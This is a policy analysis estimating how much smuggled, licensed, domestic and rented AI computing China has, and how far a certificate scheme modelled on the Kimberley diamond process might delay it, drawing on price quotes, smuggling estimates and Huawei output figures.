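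At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That was about three times the price a year earlier. For servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, they were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). If each of those servers held eight B300s, which Epoch AI prices at roughly $40,000 per chip, the asking price was about nine times the ordinary price of the chips.

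These were asking prices, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) warns that the H200 quote does not confirm a sale. It also reports that a university procurement result from October listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each. An H200 should cost somewhat more than an H100 because it has the same processing speed and more memory, but $66,000 is about twice the H100's price.

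### A higher price or fewer chips

A premium on chips raises the cost of a data centre by a smaller percentage, because the owner also pays for buildings, cooling and electricity. If chips make up 60% of the total cost, a 50% premium raises the total by 30%, and a fixed budget buys 23% less computing. If computing grows threefold each year, the delay is ln(1.3) ÷ ln(3) years, or about three months.

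Better inputs are available for the premium and the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, so production would grow about 2.1 times a year. The 60% share is still an assumption.

| Inputs | Rise in total cost | Computing a fixed budget buys | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% premium, 60% chip share, threefold growth | 30% | 23% less | 3 months |
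| Chip share of 80% | 40% | 29% less | 4 months |
| Growth of 2.1 times | 30% | 23% less | 4 months |
| Premium of 100%, the top of Epoch AI's resale range | 60% | 38% less | 5 months |
| Premium of 200%, in line with the tripled H200 quote | 120% | 55% less | 9 months |
| Premium of 200% and growth of 2.1 times | 120% | 55% less | 13 months |

The answer depends most on the premium. The table is for a buyer who smuggles every chip and cannot increase the budget, which describes China poorly. Smuggled chips were probably less than a third of China's new chips in 2026. If a scheme raised the price of a third of China's new chips by half, China's total costs would rise by about 9% and the delay would be about one month.

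China's largest technology companies also seem able to pay much more, since they are short of chips rather than money. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, for over $35 billion. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* gives a lower share of a larger total.

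The Institute for Progress found the same contrast when it studied the effects of selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same performance, and the think tank thought state subsidies could easily cover the difference. Quantity mattered far more, because the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing as China in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling, but less than four times as much with B30A exports.

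Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. This argument is convincing for a private company on a tight budget. The extra expense would matter much less to China unless it also reduced the number of chips that arrived.

### How many chips do smugglers bring into China?

The early estimates relied mostly on dealers' advertisements. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that mentioned stock averaged around 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. They used these and other reports to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from the low tens of thousands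 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI later combined two separate calculations to estimate 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One calculation starts with court cases and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of this total. The researchers reduced it for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then increased it for undiscovered smuggling. Their central guess, informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators find a quarter of the smuggled computing power. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

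The other calculation gives 700,000. It multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds some for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise fairly openly, but each one might sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

A third estimate, from ChinaTalk, is 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are close but not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

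Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Kimberley scheme's statisticians look for the same kind of mismatch in the diamond trade. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI chips at ordinary prices, it would represent about 100,000 H100s. Because this covers only one route, it is consistent with a national total of several hundred thousand, but it cannot show whether 300,000 or a million is closer.

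Epoch AI estimates that annual smuggling rose from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The trend in 2026 is unclear. Investigators broke up several large operations, but higher prices gave other dealers more reason to smuggle chips.

### Licensed H200s that China did not want

In January 2026 the United States reopened a legal route for exporting some AI chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review exports of the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them.

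The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers or use foundry capacity those orders needed. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment, so the chips passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

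The official in charge of BIS then pressed staff to approve licences for H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Few chips arrived, because the Chinese government held them back. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that customs agents had instructions to block H200s and that the two governments' conditions conflicted. The United States required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only overseas. In April the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July.

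The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, writes that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

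At $31,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 H200s. Yet two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in November that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The stockpile might include chips bought through intermediaries or chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sales, or the two people might have been wrong.

If the stockpile is real, it would weaken a trade ban. It has about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, was expected to make in 2026. Beijing was willing to leave it unused to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and could release it if a new scheme caused shortages. The stockpile also makes the high prices on the mainland poor evidence that US enforcement works, since China's own import limits contributed to them.

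### What China makes for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. In computing power, its 2026 output equals 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output that year. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory holds Huawei back most. An AI chip needs this memory beside its processor so that the processor gets data quickly enough. In late 2024, before US controls took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks from abroad. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

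| Huawei chips expected in 2026 | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | About 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 | About 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | About 40,000 |

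More than two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 computing power therefore depends on foreign memory. Smuggled memory, some of it brought in during 2025, supports roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents, although Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Huawei also drew on its stockpile of TSMC processors, estimated at more than 2.9 million in The Decoder, a technology news site.

China's own factories can now replace many of those processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC, China's largest foundry, will raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Replacing foreign memory will take longer. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

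A certificate scheme should cover this memory as well as finished chips. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, the memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausibly large, and would add about 10 million H100-equivalents. That is around $4,000 of memory per H100-equivalent, far less than the price of a smuggled Nvidia chip. If members tracked only chips, smugglers would have a strong reason to switch to memory.

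Other Chinese companies face the same shortages. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it competes with Huawei for SMIC's capacity and needs high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips, which implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

### The sum for China

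Adding these figures gives an estimate of the computing available to China at the end of 2026 with no new scheme.

| Source | Millions of H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | 1.9 | About 1.2 million legal or domestic and 0.66 million smuggled |
| Domestic chips made in 2026 | 1.1 | Huawei's expected output, divided by its 80% share |
| Legal imports in 2026 | 0.1 | H200 sales, plus a small allowance for weaker cards |
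| Chips smuggled in 2026 | 0.5 | Assumes the same amount as in 2025 |
| Rented computing | 1.0 | The Institute for Progress estimate for the end of 2026 |
| **Total** | **4.6** | |

The total leaves out the stockpile in Hong Kong and assumes that no older chips have worn out.

ChinaTalk estimated an earlier total of about 2.7 million, including rented computing. Its other estimate, based on how much computing China's AI companies needed, was 2.8 million, although the analyst admitted it involved more guesswork. If 2.7 million was the level at the end of 2025, China's computing grew about 1.7 times in a year. The table below uses that growth rate, adjusted slightly where the amount of smuggling changes.

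| Effect of a scheme running throughout 2026 | Computing lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of smuggling stops | 8% | 2 months |
| Three-quarters of smuggling stops, but extra renting replaces half the lost chips | 4% | 1 month |
| Three-quarters of smuggling stops, with smuggling at the bottom of Epoch AI's range | 4% | 1 month |
| Three-quarters of smuggling stops, with smuggling at the top of the range | 15% | 4 months |
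| All smuggling stops | 11% | 3 months |
| Three-quarters of both smuggling and renting stops | 24% | 6 months |

Rented computing affects the size of the loss most. China rents about twice as much computing as it smuggles in a year, and members can cut off rented chips that are already running, whereas border checks affect only new arrivals. The amount of smuggling has the second-largest effect. Stopping the last quarter of it would add less than a month to the loss, so an imperfect scheme could still achieve most of what border controls can.

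The first-year figures understate the long-term effect. China also has about 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers brought in before 2026, and it would have to replace them as they aged. If a scheme had stopped three-quarters of all smuggling from the beginning, China would have had about 19% less computing at the end of 2026, a delay of nearly five months.

Counting H100-equivalents also understates how valuable smuggled chips are for training, because the measure compares chips by their processing speed on paper and ignores software. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Losing 8% of total computing might therefore hurt a training project more than would be expected from the figure, if the missing chips are the ones its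 engineers would have used.

The stockpile in Hong Kong, by contrast, would reduce the loss. Stopping three-quarters of smuggling in 2026 would have kept out about 375,000 H100-equivalents, but Beijing could have more than replaced them by letting in the 600,000 stored H200s.

Two months is a third of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues guessed American developers had in late 2025, so it would matter somewhat in a close race. But this is a delay in getting computing power, and better algorithms could make the delay in developing models shorter.

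### The sum for a small country

A small country with no chip industry can probably buy chips fairly freely today, unless it is under a US arms embargo or is one of the five countries that need licences under the November 2026 rule.

Suppose such a country has 2,000 H100-equivalents and plans to buy another 4,000 over the next year. Both it and China stay outside the scheme. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

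| Source | No scheme | Ban, with renting allowed | Ban, with no renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it already owns | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Imports from members | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Imports from China | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Smuggled chips | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Domestic chips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rented computing | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6,000** | **6,000** | **3,000** |

If members allow renting, the country loses no computing, though it may pay more. If an H100 costs $31,000 and the chip makes up 60% of the total cost of ownership, owning one for five years costs about $52,000, or $10,300 a year. Renting one continuously at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year. A hospital or university that needs its chips less than about 40% of the time would save money by renting. A company that runs them day and night would pay around two and a half times as much as it would to own them, less any discount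 for a long contract.

If the country did not rent computing, it would have half of what it planned. Because its computing was going to triple over the year, this would put it about seven and a half months behind, and the delay would grow each year. The country could not make up the loss by building chip factories, as China might, and Chinese suppliers would have few chips to spare while their own customers were short of them.

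States under a US arms embargo have already suffered much of this loss. BIS's January rule gave China a way to buy the H200, but officials still refuse licences by default for countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. A membership scheme would add little except better checks on smuggled chips and rented computing.

### Does scarcity buy time or build a rival industry?

Supporters of chip controls argue that delaying China is valuable even if it eventually catches up. Critics reply that every chip withheld becomes a sale for Huawei, so a ban weakens itself. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

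Chinese suppliers have gained customers. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), from a Taiwanese market research firm, projects that domestic chips will make up nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year and is adding two dedicated factories. But domestic market share can rise simply because imports fall. Huawei's output is growing quickly but is still tiny next to Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

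The switch to Chinese chips has gone further in running models than in training them. Memory speed often matters more than processor speed when running a model. Epoch AI finds that the Ascend 950DT, at an assumed price of about $20,000, may match the B300 in memory speed per dollar, although the B300 delivers more than three times as much processing per dollar. Training on Chinese chips is harder but may now be feasible. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

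Grey-market prices suggest that Chinese chips are still a poor substitute for many buyers. Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and has half the processing speed of an H100, which works out to about $40,000 per H100-equivalent. The price of an H200 in the university procurement result was about $66,000. Some buyers evidently think Nvidia's software and reliability are worth the difference, or can't get enough Huawei chips.

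The H200 episode weakens Huang's argument that access to American chips keeps China dependent on them. Beijing responded to the offer in January 2026 by restricting imports and telling companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. Earlier US controls may well have persuaded Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, and nobody can know what it would have done without those controls. But by 2026 it was pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not Washington sold it chips, so a crackdown on smuggling would probably add little to that effort.

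Extra demand also can't produce more chips while memory is short. China's main memory maker, CXMT, already plans to raise its high-bandwidth memory capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Cutting off smuggled chips would hardly speed up either company.

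The critics' argument about software is stronger. Engineers who have to use Huawei's chips find and fix faults, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to use. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. But when those chips are scarce, more developers turn to Huawei's, and the resulting software improvements would outlast any shortage of memory.

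A ban on smuggled chips would matter less as Chinese output grew. In 2028, if Huawei and its rivals depended on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would still be about a quarter of China's new supply. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The same amount of smuggling would then be only 3% or 4% of new supply. Smuggled chips will also become more powerful, so their share would actually fall more slowly.

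The Kimberley scheme's trade ban took effect two years and eight months after the first meeting. If governments began negotiating a chip scheme in January 2027 and kept to the same pace, it would take effect in September 2029. By then, it might have lost much of its power to delay China.
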